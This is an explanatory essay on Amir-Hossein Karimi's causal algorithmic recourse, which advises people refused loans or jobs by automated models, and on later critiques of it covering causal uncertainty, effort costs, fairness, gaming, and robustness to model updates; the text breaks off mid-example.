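# Critiques of Amir-Hossein Karimi's causal recourse and what they mean for accountable automated decisions

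## What is causal recourse, and what did Karimi claim for it?

Causal recourse is a method for advising people whom an automated system has turned down, such as loan or job applicants who scored below a predictive model's threshold. Computer scientists use the word "recourse" for a person's ability to reverse an unfavourable automated decision through their own actions. The causal version recommends the actions that would reverse the decision with the least effort, taking into account how those actions would affect the person's other circumstances. For instance, a raise tends to increase a person's savings too, and both may improve their score with a lender.

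Amir-Hossein Karimi is the main proponent of causal recourse. The University of Waterloo's page *Amir-Hossein Karimi* lists him as an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering and holder of the university's Val O'Donovan Chair in Trustworthy AI. He developed the method while at ETH Zurich and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, chiefly with Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera, and worked on related papers with Gilles Barthe and Julius von Kügelgen.

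The founding statement of causal recourse is *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020), presented in March 2021 at FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They claimed that if a lender knows how an applicant's features cause one another, it can find actions that are certain to reverse the decision and that require no more effort from the applicant than the advice earlier methods gave. Much of the later argument is about the condition that the lender has this knowledge.

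### Explaining a decision and recommending an action

The earlier methods produced counterfactual explanations, which state how a person's recorded features would have had to differ for the decision to be favourable. For example, a rejected applicant might be told, "With $5,000 more in the bank, you would have got the loan." Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the idea in 2017, and it caught on quickly. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues reviewed more than fifty technical papers in *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) and found that the vast majority dealt with such explanations.

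Their survey opens with a 28-year-old software engineer whose mortgage application a bank's model has rejected. She wants to know why the bank refused her and what she can do to get the loan in future. The survey's main point is that these questions need different knowledge. The first can be answered by knowing how the model turns inputs into decisions, which is enough to describe a profile it would have accepted. The second is how she could acquire such a profile, which depends on how salaries, savings and debts affect one another. The bank's model was fitted to predict repayment and contains no such information. It would give the same score to a given bank balance whether she had saved the money or received it as a gift.

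Researchers had already noticed part of this gap. In 2019 Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu restricted the search to features that a person can change, which ruled out advice such as becoming younger. But they still treated the differences between the applicant's profile and the acceptable profile as the changes the applicant should make. Karimi and colleagues pointed out that this assumes changing those features leaves every other feature the same. It also assumes that distance equals effort, so that the nearest acceptable profile is the easiest to reach.

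### The loan example

Their illustration uses two features, salary and bank balance. An applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender's model adds the salary to five times the balance and grants the loan if the total reaches $225,000. This applicant's total is $75,000 + 5 × $25,000 = $200,000, so the application falls $25,000 short.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in one number that would close the gap while the other stays fixed. A salary of $100,000 (a 33% rise) would be enough. So would a balance of $30,000 (a 20% rise), because the model gives each dollar of balance five times the weight of a dollar of salary.

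Now suppose that people looking to buy a home save 30% of their salary. A $10,000 raise then adds $3,000 to savings, and the new total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, which is exactly enough. Each extra dollar of salary adds $2.50 to the score, $1 directly and $1.50 through the extra 30 cents of savings. Someone who followed the first explanation and waited for a $25,000 raise would have ended with a total of $262,500, which is $37,500 more than they needed.

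(It is best not to press the example on timing. The equation treats the balance as a level that follows salary, where a real balance fills up year by year. A person who truly banked 30% of $75,000 would put away $22,500 a year and clear the $5,000 gap in about three months with no raise at all.)

### How the method works

The method uses three terms from the theory of causation, mostly due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal graph is a diagram of which variables directly influence which others. In the loan example, it has an arrow from salary to balance and arrows from both to the decision. It has no arrow from balance to salary, because a larger balance does not raise a person's salary. A correlation between the two would not show this difference, because correlation has no direction.

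A structural causal model adds the quantities. In the formal definition that Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, take from Pearl, it has four parts: the observed variables, the unobserved factors, a function that fixes each observed variable from its direct causes and its unobserved factors, and a probability distribution over the unobserved factors. For the applicant's savings the function is

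balance = 0.3 × salary + *U*

where *U* stands for everything about the person's savings that salary does not account for, such as an inheritance or an expensive hobby.

An intervention represents an action by setting a variable to a chosen value and deleting the equation that used to determine it. The other equations still hold, so a raise changes the applicant's savings balance, but increasing the balance by borrowing $5,000 from a relative does not change the salary.

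Karimi and colleagues use Pearl's three-step procedure to predict what an action will do for one person. The first step, abduction, infers the unobserved factors from the person's record. This applicant has $25,000, and 30% of the salary is $22,500, so *U* must be $2,500. The second step, action, sets the salary to $85,000. The third, prediction, runs the remaining equations with the same *U*, which gives 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000. The first step makes the answer specific to this applicant. Another applicant on the same salary with a different *U* would end up with a different balance, and might need a bigger raise or none.

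With that in hand, the recommendation is the solution to an optimisation problem. Write *x* for the person's recorded features, *h* for the lender's model, *F* for the structural equations, and *a* for an action. Then the task is to

minimise cost(*a*; *x*), subject to *h*(*x*′) ≠ *h*(*x*), where *x*′ = *F*ₐ(*F*⁻¹(*x*)).

The last expression combines the three steps. *F*⁻¹ recovers the unobserved factors, and *F*ₐ is the set of equations after the action has replaced some of them. Two further constraints require that the person can perform the action and that the resulting profile is plausible. The earlier methods solved nearly the same problem, but they set *x*′ equal to *x* plus the person's changes and held everything else fixed.

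The prediction is simple when each equation is a function of a feature's direct causes plus an unobserved factor *U* (an "additive noise" model). A feature that the person acts on takes its new value. Any other feature changes by the difference between its function's values for the new and old causes, because *U* cancels out. A computer can therefore search over actions with the tools researchers had already built for finding counterfactual explanations.

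The causal view also divides features into three groups: those a person can act on directly, such as a bank balance; those nobody can change, such as race; and those that change only as a result of other changes, such as a credit score, which improves when an applicant pays down debt. Without a causal model, recourse can't account for the third group, because it assumes that a feature changes only if somebody changes it directly. Karimi and his co-authors also allow for actions that add to a variable while its usual causes continue to affect it, as when someone borrows from family and goes on saving as before. They left for later work the case in which one action changes several features at once, such as taking a better-paid job, which raises income but resets length of employment to zero.

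### When ordinary advice fails

How bad is it to read advice straight off a counterfactual explanation? Proposition 3.1 in the FAccT paper gives a sharp answer. A person who changes the listed features is, in general, guaranteed to arrive at the profile in the explanation, and so to get the favourable decision, only if those features have no effect on any other feature. The proof is short. If the changed features have no effects downstream, everything else stays where it was and the person lands exactly on the described profile. If they do have effects, some other feature shifts, the person lands somewhere else, and nothing ensures that the lender's model accepts that other place. (The proof sets aside oddities such as an effect that happens to be flat over the relevant range.)

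Ordinary advice can lack a guarantee and still work, as both pieces of advice do in the loan example. The $5,000 in savings works because a balance has no effect on salary, and the $25,000 raise is far more than the applicant needs. Plečko and colleagues describe a case where the advice fails outright. A lender grants a loan when income exceeds spending by at least 1 unit, and an applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. Ordinary advice is to raise income by 0.5. But if the applicant spends half of every extra unit earned, the required raise is 1, and an applicant who spends all of the extra income can never qualify by earning more.

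The applicant could avoid this problem by keeping the other features from changing, for example by taking the raise and freezing all spending. But freezing spending is a second action that may not be possible, and the explanation did not include the effort it requires.

Karimi and colleagues add a companion result, Proposition 4.1: the best causal action never costs more than an action taken from a counterfactual explanation, provided that the latter works. This is true almost by definition, because the causal search covers every feasible action, including the one from the explanation, and picks the lowest-cost one that succeeds. But the guarantee depends on the search using the right causal model. Otherwise, an action that succeeds according to the lender's equations may fail in practice.

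### The demonstration on German credit data

To estimate the possible savings, the authors used gender, age, credit amount and repayment period from a standard dataset of German credit applicants. They drew the causal graph themselves, with gender and age influencing the amount and the amount influencing the period, and fitted the equations by linear regression. Age could only go up. The applicant could change the amount, and the period could change only as a result.

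One man in the data was 32 and asked to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, and the model classed him as a risk. The older method's recommendation amounted to waiting six years. The causal method's was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. The smaller loan also shortened the repayment period to 22 months. This side effect presumably changed the model's decision, because otherwise the older method would have found the same low-effort answer. The authors report that the causal method's recommendation required 42% less effort.

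Across 50 refused applicants, the older methods' recommendations required on average 39% (±24 points) more effort than the causal ones when the lender's model was a logistic regression, and 65% (±8 points) more when it was a decision tree.

These figures show less than they seem to. Proposition 4.1 nearly guaranteed that the causal advice would require less effort, so the experiment adds only the size of the difference. That size depends on a causal graph that Karimi and his co-authors assumed and a cost function they chose, which divides each change by the feature's range in the data and adds up the results. The 42% figure implies that asking for $800 less takes the same effort as waiting about two and a half years, which may be true for some people. No applicant was consulted, and none of the 50 carried out either kind of advice, so the experiment illustrates the mathematics but doesn't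 show whether the recommendations would work for real people.

### What the authors conceded

Karimi and his co-authors acknowledged most of this. They wrote that their primary limitation was relying on the true causal model, meaning both the graph and the equations, which people rarely know in practice. The exact method also requires that the features have no hidden common causes, that the equations can be run backwards to recover the unobserved factors, and that the causal laws stay the same between the refusal and the next application.

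Karimi and his coauthors replied that the problem faces anyone who recommends actions. A lender who gives out counterfactual explanations as advice is tacitly assuming a causal model in which no feature affects any other. This seems right as a criticism of the older methods, but it doesn't help the lender find the correct causal graph. It also doesn't apply to someone who offers a counterfactual explanation only as an explanation, and Karimi and his coauthors thought such explanations were still useful for auditing models.

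Their later survey reports the follow-up result that recourse cannot be guaranteed without complete knowledge of the true model. It also describes methods that aim for a high probability of success when only the graph is known. Plečko and colleagues, who are outside Karimi's group, call the original version's demand for a full structural causal model "too stringent for most practical applications". *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026), from Karimi's own group at Waterloo, observes that most causal recourse methods still take one graph as given, even though observational data alone cannot single one out.

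The survey by Karimi and colleagues lists further assumptions that the field had mostly left unstated: the lender's model stays fixed, applicants report their features truthfully and do not game the system, and all parties agree on what to minimise.

That last assumption leads back to cost. The FAccT paper calls for research into what properties a cost function should have, including whether it should differ from person to person. The survey also explains why distance is a poor stand-in for effort. Distance is usually the same in both directions, but spending $500 is easier than saving it. The survey concludes that definitions of effort "cannot arise from a technical perspective alone" and does not supply one.

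## Does a lender know enough about causes and effort to give sound advice?

In the loan example, a $10,000 raise is enough because the applicant saves 30% of it. Suppose this applicant would save only 20% of any extra salary. The raise then adds $2,000 to the balance instead of $3,000, the score comes to 85,000 + 5 × 27,000 = $220,000, and the lender refuses the loan a second time. (Karimi's papers do not include this variant, but the arithmetic follows from the lender's formula.) If *s* is the share of extra salary that the applicant saves, each extra dollar of salary adds 1 + 5*s* dollars to the score. Closing the $25,000 gap therefore takes

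raise = 25,000 / (1 + 5*s*).

That is $10,000 at a savings rate of 30%, $12,500 at 20%, and $25,000 for someone who saves none of it.

The lender can't work out the applicant's savings rate, *s*, from an application that shows one salary and one balance. It can compare the balances of people on different salaries, but that is information about other people. The $25,000 raise in the ordinary counterfactual explanation looked wasteful when the savings rate was known, but it would have worked at any rate of zero or more. Asking for a larger raise than necessary guards against a wrong equation, but the applicant has to make the extra effort.

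### Two models that fit the same data

Without knowing the true structural equations, nobody can in general guarantee that an action that affects other features will reverse the decision. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that this holds "irrespective of the amount and type of available data".

The proof uses two causal models that make the same predictions about everything anyone could observe, including the results of randomised experiments, but different predictions about one person. Plečko and colleagues give a simpler pair. To illustrate their symbols, suppose that a budgeting course affects a credit score and that the lender requires a score of 1. Without the course, people's scores follow a bell curve around 0. With it, they follow the same curve around 1. In the first model, unobserved factors move a person's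 score in the same direction whether or not the person takes the course. In the second, the course reverses the effect of those factors, so someone who would score above average without it would score below average with it. Because flipping a symmetric curve leaves it unchanged, an experiment that assigned the course at random would give the same results under both models.

Suppose an applicant who has not taken the course scores 0.5. Under the first model, the course raises the score to 1.5 and the applicant gets the loan. Under the second, the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 after the course, and the lender refuses again. To find out which model is right, the lender would have to see the same person at the same moment both with and without the course.

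The second model is contrived, since it is hard to think of a course that turns every careful spender into a careless one and vice versa. But the objection still holds if the course only helps some people more than others for reasons that no record shows, because the average benefit is then a poor guide to what this applicant will gain. Even knowing the true equations does not always settle the outcome, because, as Karimi and colleagues note, a person's record may fit several values of the unobserved factors.

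Their result does not apply to actions that affect no other feature, such as adding $5,000 to the bank balance. Ordinary counterfactual explanations already came with a guarantee for the same actions. So a lender who lacks the true equations can promise success only for actions that the older advice already covered. For these, causal recourse adds only a graph that shows which actions affect no other feature.

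### Settling for advice that probably works

Karimi and his co-authors responded by replacing the guarantee with a probability. They proposed two methods that do not require the equations, provided the causal graph is known and the features have no hidden common causes.

One method uses Gaussian processes, a statistical technique that averages over many possible curves instead of choosing the single best fit. It assumes that each feature is some unknown function of its direct causes plus bell-shaped noise. For any action, it gives a spread of possible outcomes for this particular applicant. The method then recommends the cheapest action for which

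average predicted score − γ × standard deviation ≥ 0.5,

where 0.5 is the threshold for approval and γ sets how cautious the advice should be.

The other, the subpopulation method, estimates the action's average outcome for people who match the applicant on the features that the action cannot affect. It assumes nothing about the form of the equations and doesn't try to infer the applicant's own unobserved factors, so in the loan example it ignores the $2,500 the applicant has beyond what the salary predicts. The expected balance is then 30% of the new salary, and the salary needed is $90,000 (since 90,000 + 5 × 27,000 = 225,000). That is a raise of $15,000 instead of $10,000, before any margin for caution.

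To test the methods, Karimi and colleagues simulated a population of loan applicants with seven features: age, gender, education, income, savings, loan amount and repayment period. Because they wrote the simulation's equations themselves, they could check whether each piece of advice would have worked. The table shows validity for three kinds of lender's model, and the size of the recommended changes (as a percentage of the features' ranges) for the first kind only.

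| Source of the equations | Validity, linear logistic regression | Cost, linear logistic regression | Validity, neural network | Validity, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 | 100% | 100% |
| Linear fit | 19% | 15.4 | 80% | 94% |
| Kernel fit (a flexible curve) | 41% | 15.6 | 87% | 92% |
| Gaussian process | 100% | 18.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Subpopulation method | 94% | 23.7 | 95% | 100% |

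With logistic regression, the linear fit's advice took almost as much effort to follow as the correct advice and still failed four times out of five. This is probably because the easiest successful action takes a person only just over the threshold, so a small error in the wrong direction means another refusal. The Gaussian process avoided this with advice that took 14% more effort than the correct advice, and the subpopulation method with advice that took 50% more. The two simpler fits had no safety margin, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from modelling the uncertainty well and how much came from the extra effort. The linear fit's 19% success rate is also the worst of the three cases, and with a random forest even the linear fit did well.

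Every method in the table received the correct graph. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, listed the purely synthetic data as an understandable weakness, because true causal models are not generally available. The 100% success rate is for a lender who has the correct graph and faces no hidden common causes.

Suppose instead that family wealth raises both salaries and savings. Applicants might then have 30 cents more in savings for each extra dollar of salary, while each dollar of a raise would add only 20 cents to any one person's savings. That difference is enough to make the application at $220,000 fail. A Gaussian process fitted to these applicants would estimate 30 cents, and more data would only narrow its uncertainty around that figure, because the uncertainty is about the shape of the curve and not whether the curve is causal.

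Karimi and colleagues say that causal reasoning from observational data alone requires, at minimum, a known causal graph and no hidden common causes. Where part of the graph is unknown, they suggest recommending only actions whose effects the lender can still work out. They also argue that drawing the graph helps because lenders and applicants can then challenge it. That seems right, but an applicant would need to know a lot about household finance to spot the missing arrow from family wealth.

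### The applicant who comes back

The exact method and the Gaussian process method both assume that a person's unobserved factors are the same at the second application as at the first. Plečko and colleagues object that time passes in between, and circumstances change with it. They use the example of a student who fails an exam and is about to retake it. The score is

score = *X* + 2 × ability − stress + sleep,

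where *X* is 1 if the student attends office hours and 0 if not. The pass mark is 1. Ability, stress and sleep are unobserved, and each follows a standard bell curve around 0.

For a student who skipped office hours and scored 0, a strict counterfactual holds all three unobserved factors (ability, stress and sleep) fixed, so attending raises the score from 0 to exactly 1, a certain pass. This result follows from Plečko and colleagues' equation, though they don't state it. In reality, only ability carries over to the retake. When the researchers redraw stress and sleep, the predicted score spreads evenly around 1 and the student has a 50% chance of passing.

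The same equation gives this student about a 29% chance of passing the retake without attending office hours. Attending raises that chance by about 21 percentage points, whereas the strict counterfactual implies that attending decides whether the student passes. To have a 90% chance of passing, the student would need another 2.3 points, more than twice what office hours provide.

The 2020 paper partly anticipated this. One of its reviewers asked whether recourse should hold a person's unobserved factors fixed. The published version says that lasting facts about the person should stay fixed, while surroundings that may change between loan applications are better redrawn, as in the subpopulation method. It also says a lender can decide this separately for each feature. So Plečko and colleagues overstate slightly when they write that the earlier work does not consider the possibility.

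The earlier work does not cover the intermediate case, in which some of the factors behind a single feature persist and others do not. The prediction for a student who scored −3 depends on which factors persist. If all of them stay fixed, going to office hours raises the score to −2, and the student is certain to fail. If all of them are redrawn, including ability, the student has a 50% chance of passing. If ability stays fixed and the rest are redrawn, the chance is about 14%.

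A lender cannot tell from first applications how much persists. Plečko and colleagues propose either calculating the chance of success under a range of assumptions or estimating the persistence from what they call recourse data, which are records of the same people before and after they act on advice. These records are the closest anyone can get to seeing one person both with and without the action, though whatever else changed in the meantime also affects the comparison.

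They tried this on a dataset of 10,459 applicants for home equity credit, but had to simulate the "after" records. They also assume that the causal graph is correct and that there are no hidden common causes, and they leave for future work cases where unobserved factors influence who follows the advice. For example, determined people may be more likely both to follow it and to succeed. Still, this is the most practical proposal in the debate, because a lender that gives advice could start keeping such records straight away.

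### What counts as effort

Even a lender with a perfect causal model would need to know which of the actions that would get the loan approved is easiest for the applicant. In the German credit demonstration, the 32-year-old man could wait six years, or wait one year and borrow $800 less. Karimi and colleagues scored the second option as 42% less effort.

At that score, borrowing $800 less counts as much as waiting about two and a half years. If borrowing less were twice as hard for this man as the formula assumes, the second option would be as hard as 1 + 5 = 6 years of waiting, the same as the first. If it were any harder, the first option would be easier, though the search might then find some third combination. The $800 is 41% of the loan he asked for, and someone who needs the full amount to replace a van may well find borrowing less that hard.

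The doubling could also come from a change in the data, even if nothing about the man changed. Because the formula divides each change by the feature's range (the gap between the largest and smallest values in the data), halving the range of loan amounts doubles the effort it assigns to every reduction. So a lender that stopped making its largest loans could, after enough years, reverse the ranking of these two options for someone who wanted less than $2,000. A range measures how much people differ from one another, which has no obvious connection to how hard it is for one of them to change.

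Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan had warned of this in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). They argued that features have no natural common scale, and that a change in a feature does not always correspond to a definite action. Both problems affect the sum in the cost function. For example, a job change that affects both income and length of employment is one action, but a formula that counts each changed feature separately counts it twice.

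Later researchers have tried to learn the cost function instead of assuming it. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020) starts from the observation that experts find it hard to put a number on the difficulty of changing a feature but easy to compare two features. Raising one's income, for instance, is plainly harder than changing one's number of bank accounts. The Bradley–Terry model turns such comparisons into costs. If β₁ and β₂ are the costs of two features, the probability that an expert judges the first harder to change is

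*e*^β₁ / (*e*^β₁ + *e*^β₂).

If experts pick income as harder to change than another feature nine times out of ten, its cost is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. Such comparisons rank features, but a lender can't tell from them alone how many dollars of borrowing equal a year of waiting. The experts may also be wrong about what applicants find hard.

Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, report that nobody had seriously benchmarked cost functions before, either computationally or from a human perspective. Methods built on the Bradley–Terry model did best on their four tests, but only when large language models replaced human judges and supplied many more comparisons. *Follow the Herd* (2026) instead uses what people actually did, treating a change as easy if people in a similar situation often went on to make it. But an easy change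 can be rare because nobody suggested it. For example, perhaps few refused applicants think of asking for a smaller loan.

There is a little evidence on whether people act on advice that requires only small changes. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, noted that the field had never checked this assumption, and tested it on 362 people. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises their main finding as a moderate correlation between distance and willingness to act. It also reran the test on German credit data, using the language model GPT-5 mini in place of the participants to rate 200 plans for 39 rejected applicants. The rank correlation between a shorter distance and greater willingness was 0.50. Distance seems to be some guide to effort, but too rough to settle a choice as close as the 32-year-old's.

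The obvious alternative is to ask the applicant. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) criticises cost functions that stay fixed after deployment and cannot depend on anything outside the model, which would rule out factors such as an illness or a sick parent. It proposes revising the weights in response to users' feedback. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) adapts causal recourse so that each person can exclude some features and mark others as harder to change. This approach seems the most promising because only the applicant knows what the $800 is for.

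### Unequal burdens

A refusal can be harder for some groups to reverse than for others. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can happen even when the decisions pass standard tests of fairness. In its example, a lender approves everyone whose income is above a threshold, which is also the average income in each of two groups. The lender approves half of each group, and its predictions are perfect. But incomes in one group are twice as spread out, so its refused members fall short by twice as much on average.

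They propose two criteria. The group criterion requires the easiest successful action to take the same effort, on average, for the refused members of each group. The stricter individual criterion requires the action to take a person the same effort as it would have if that person had belonged to another group, with the unobserved factors unchanged.

An analysis of census data on American workers found large violations of the individual criterion. The model gave one young married salesman a cost of 6.2 if he was a US national and 64.2 if he was a foreign national, although the classifier did not use nationality as an input. It advised him to complete professional school in the first case, and to become self-employed and work 92 hours a week in the second.

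These numbers have the same problems as the cost function. The foreign counterpart would go from 27.8 hours a week to 92, so his cost of 64.2 is the number of extra hours. The US national's cost comes from education, which the dataset records in levels. The tenfold gap therefore compares hours of work with levels of schooling. A 92-hour week is terrible advice, but professional school takes years and a lot of money, and these figures don't show how much worse off the foreign national is. The individual criterion also depends on what would have happened to one person under a different nationality, which no data can confirm.

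One remedy is to remove every input that the protected characteristic influences. This guarantees that the individual criterion holds if both versions of a person have the same available actions and those actions take the same effort. However, accuracy fell from about 87% to 65% in one of the simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues. Equalising the average effort between groups can also hide a difference in how many people have to make that effort, because the average covers only those whom the lender refused. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, 2026) sets out further limits of equalising effort. It proposes an alternative that aims to minimise the worst burden on any group, and on real datasets this reduced the burden on all groups without lowering overall accuracy.

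Von Kügelgen, Karimi and their co-authors also suggest changing applicants' circumstances instead of the classifier, for example through subsidies or tax breaks for the group that needs more effort to get a loan, but no lender can do that by itself.

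## Does the advice help people qualify, and does it survive a change of model?

The applicant in the loan example can also get the loan by borrowing $5,000 from a relative. By the standard of Karimi's method, this is good advice because it reverses the decision and may take little effort. But the extra debt makes the applicant, if anything, less likely to repay the lender.

Acceptance is a favourable decision, and improvement is a real gain in what the decision tries to predict, here the ability to repay. Gaming is an action that brings acceptance without improvement. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) argue in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* that good advice should lead to both acceptance and improvement, but that causal recourse aims only at acceptance.

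### Cough drops and Covid

Their example is a hospital that screens visitors who have no recent test certificate. A model uses vaccination status and symptoms to estimate whether a visitor has Covid, and the hospital admits only those at low risk. Vaccination makes infection less likely, and infection causes symptoms. Taking cough drops reduces a visitor's symptoms and so changes the model's diagnosis, but it does not change whether the visitor is infected.

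Causal recourse can recommend the cough drops because its causal model covers the features and the decision but has no variable for the infection itself. Without that variable, symptoms are just another feature that a person can change, and changing them is the easiest way to get a favorable decision.

The improvement-focused method adds the true outcome *Y* to the causal model and changes the constraint. Karimi's method looks for the cheapest action that makes the prediction favourable. The new method looks for the cheapest action *a* that satisfies

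P(*Y* = 1 after *a*, given the person's record) ≥ γ,

where *Y* = 1 is the good outcome (no infection, or a repaid loan) and γ is the confidence required. Only an action that affects *Y* can raise this probability, so the method recommends vaccination and never cough drops.

The model must still accept the visitor after they improve. If its scores remain accurate after people act, the chance of acceptance is at least (γ − *t*)/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the threshold for approval. This is because accurate scores must average γ and no score can exceed 1, which limits how many can fall below *t*. With a threshold of 0.5, the guaranteed chance is 0.45/0.5 = 90% when γ is 95%, but only 50% when γ is 75%.

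König and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated datasets, giving each method the correct causal knowledge it needed. In the three datasets where gaming was possible and took little effort, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse produced almost no improvement. In one of these, the task was to predict programming skill from features such as university degrees and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Both older methods recommended only changes to people's GitHub profiles, such as adding commits (saved changes to code). The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or gaining experience.

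The average effort required was about 4.2 for the improvement-focused method and between 1.3 and 1.7 for causal recourse. In the fourth dataset, where every feature was a cause of the outcome and gaming was impossible, causal recourse led to improvement only about half the time. This is because it aims for a score of 0.5, and an accurate score of 0.5 means a 50% chance of being qualified.

An applicant might reasonably prefer the advice that takes less effort. König and colleagues reply that a lender who promises to accept applicants who game the model is promising to misclassify people, and that without such a promise, an applicant may follow the advice and still be refused by a later model. They accept that gaming may be justified when the model's task is morally questionable. Their reply is strongest where a wrong acceptance hurts someone, such as a hospital patient or a borrower who can't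 afford the loan.

The hospital could instead give symptoms less weight in its model, so that cough drops no longer help. But symptoms are good evidence of infection, so the model would become less accurate for everyone.

### Advice that stops at the threshold

Even if no applicant games the system, a change of model can undo least-effort advice as easily as a wrong causal equation can, because the advice leaves no margin above the approval threshold. If the lender in the loan example has lowered the multiplier on the balance from 5 to 4.9 by the time the applicant gets the $10,000 raise, the score is 85,000 + 4.9 × 28,000 = $222,200, and the lender refuses again.

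*Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju, 2020) was the first study of this problem. It showed that updating a model on new data can invalidate earlier advice, and that advice requiring less effort to follow is more likely to be invalidated. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) responded with a method that looks for advice that still works under the worst model change within set limits. It also proved a bound on the extra effort this advice requires.

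Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021) worked on a related problem in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, seeking advice that survives small disturbances to a person's features. For a linear model with independent features, this means aiming a fixed margin above the threshold, as Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*. In the loan example, each dollar of salary adds $2.50 to the score, so a margin of $10,000 means a raise of $14,000 instead of $10,000, or 40% more. That advice would survive the change from 5 to 4.9.

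Newer methods choose the margin more carefully. A lender can usually train many models that are about equally accurate, and any of them might replace the current one. *ElliCE* (2026) approximates this set of models and finds advice that works for every model in the approximation.

*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) tested three robust methods, including *ElliCE*, in 7,020 runs on 39 datasets. More robust advice tended to widen the gap between groups in the effort required. This is because the safest advice is to resemble the people who received most of the favourable outcomes in past data, and they mostly belong to the majority group.

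They propose that the lender train several equally good candidates when it updates its model, and deploy the one that keeps the most past advice valid. If a piece of advice has a 50% chance of remaining valid after a random update, the chance that it remains valid under at least one of three candidates is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. This calculation is for one applicant, but the lender has to use the same model for everybody, and the candidate that keeps one person's advice valid may invalidate another's.

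### When there are only so many places

A lender or employer with a fixed number of places may refuse people who followed its advice even if its scoring model never changes. Ceccon and colleagues illustrate this with four candidates for two places. The two who miss out are told to reach the winning score of 0.51, and both do. They reapply alongside two newcomers, one of whom scores higher than they do, so only one of the two reapplicants gets in.

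In one study's simulations, only about 40% of the people who reached the previous threshold and reapplied were accepted. A system trained by trial and error set higher targets, which made the advice more reliable but meant fewer people managed to carry it out. The targets had to be higher still for the advice to remain valid for five rounds of applications instead of one.

*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) measured how much effort this can take. On Californian income data, letting people make larger changes raised the share of refused people who were later accepted from 9.6% to 51.4%, while the average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11. Setting the same target for everyone got about the same share accepted with an effort of 0.61.

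A fixed number of places also limits how many people advice can help. If 40% of applicants can be accepted, at most two-thirds of the other 60% can ever get in, and only by displacing everyone who was accepted before. Better advice doesn't raise this limit, even if it leads to real improvement, since someone can become fully able to do a job and still rank below the last person hired.

### Advice that undoes itself

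In most work on robustness, the model changes for reasons unrelated to the advice. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the advice itself causes the change. Their example is a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for software engineering jobs. In past data, good candidates often had either a master's degree in the subject or a lot of GitHub activity. The company might therefore advise rejected applicants to get the degree or make regular commits.

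The degree teaches software engineering, so it should remain a good sign of skill. But software can generate daily commits automatically. If many people use it to do so, GitHub activity stops indicating skill. A model retrained on the new applicants will then give that activity little or no weight and will again reject the people who followed the advice.

The authors call advice performatively valid if the retrained model still accepts everyone whom the original model would have accepted once they had followed it. This must hold whatever share of the new data comes from people who followed the advice. They assume the threshold stays fixed, so their results don't cover competition for limited places.

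Advice passes this test if, given a person's new features, knowing that they acted on advice would not help predict whether they are qualified. When there are no hidden common causes, advice can fail only if it tells people to change an effect of being qualified, such as GitHub activity, or if the decision or recommendation depends on such an effect, even if the advice is to change a cause.

#### Changing an effect

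We can calculate the damage from changing an effect in their example of a psychiatric patient who applies to spend a day outside a closed facility. A model adds the patient's long-term score to the score from a quick examination that day, and grants leave if the total is at least 0. Higher scores indicate a safer patient. A patient with a long-term score of −1 needs +1 in the examination. Among patients who answer honestly, half of those with these two scores are safe to go out.

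Now suppose that patients learn which answers to give. A coached result of +1 gives no information about the patient, so only the long-term score of −1 is informative, and only 16% of patients with that score are safe. Adding coached patients to the training data lowers the estimate for this pair of scores below 50%, and the retrained model refuses leave. In theory, even a few coached patients are enough, because the advice took them exactly to the threshold.

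#### When even a degree fails

The other problem is harder to see because the advice looks sound. In König and colleagues' example, half the applicants have a degree. Whether someone is qualified also depends on their autonomy, an unobserved factor spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one need more than 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without one, only the qualified are.

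The model accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified. Applicants with a degree have a 55% chance, so it accepts them. It also accepts people who have no degree but are active on GitHub, all of whom are qualified. It rejects only those with neither, and they all have an autonomy below 0.55.

These people now get a degree, so they need an autonomy of 0.45 to qualify. Only those with an autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified, about 18% of the group (0.10/0.55). The original model accepts the whole group, because on paper they look just like the original graduates. The table shows what happens if this group makes up 20% of the data when the company retrains its model.

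| Applicants with a degree and GitHub activity | Share of all data | Chance of being qualified | Qualified, as a share of all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the degree from the start | 40% | 55% | 22% |
| Got the degree on advice | 20% | 18% | 3.6% |
| Both groups together | 60% | 43% | 25.6% |

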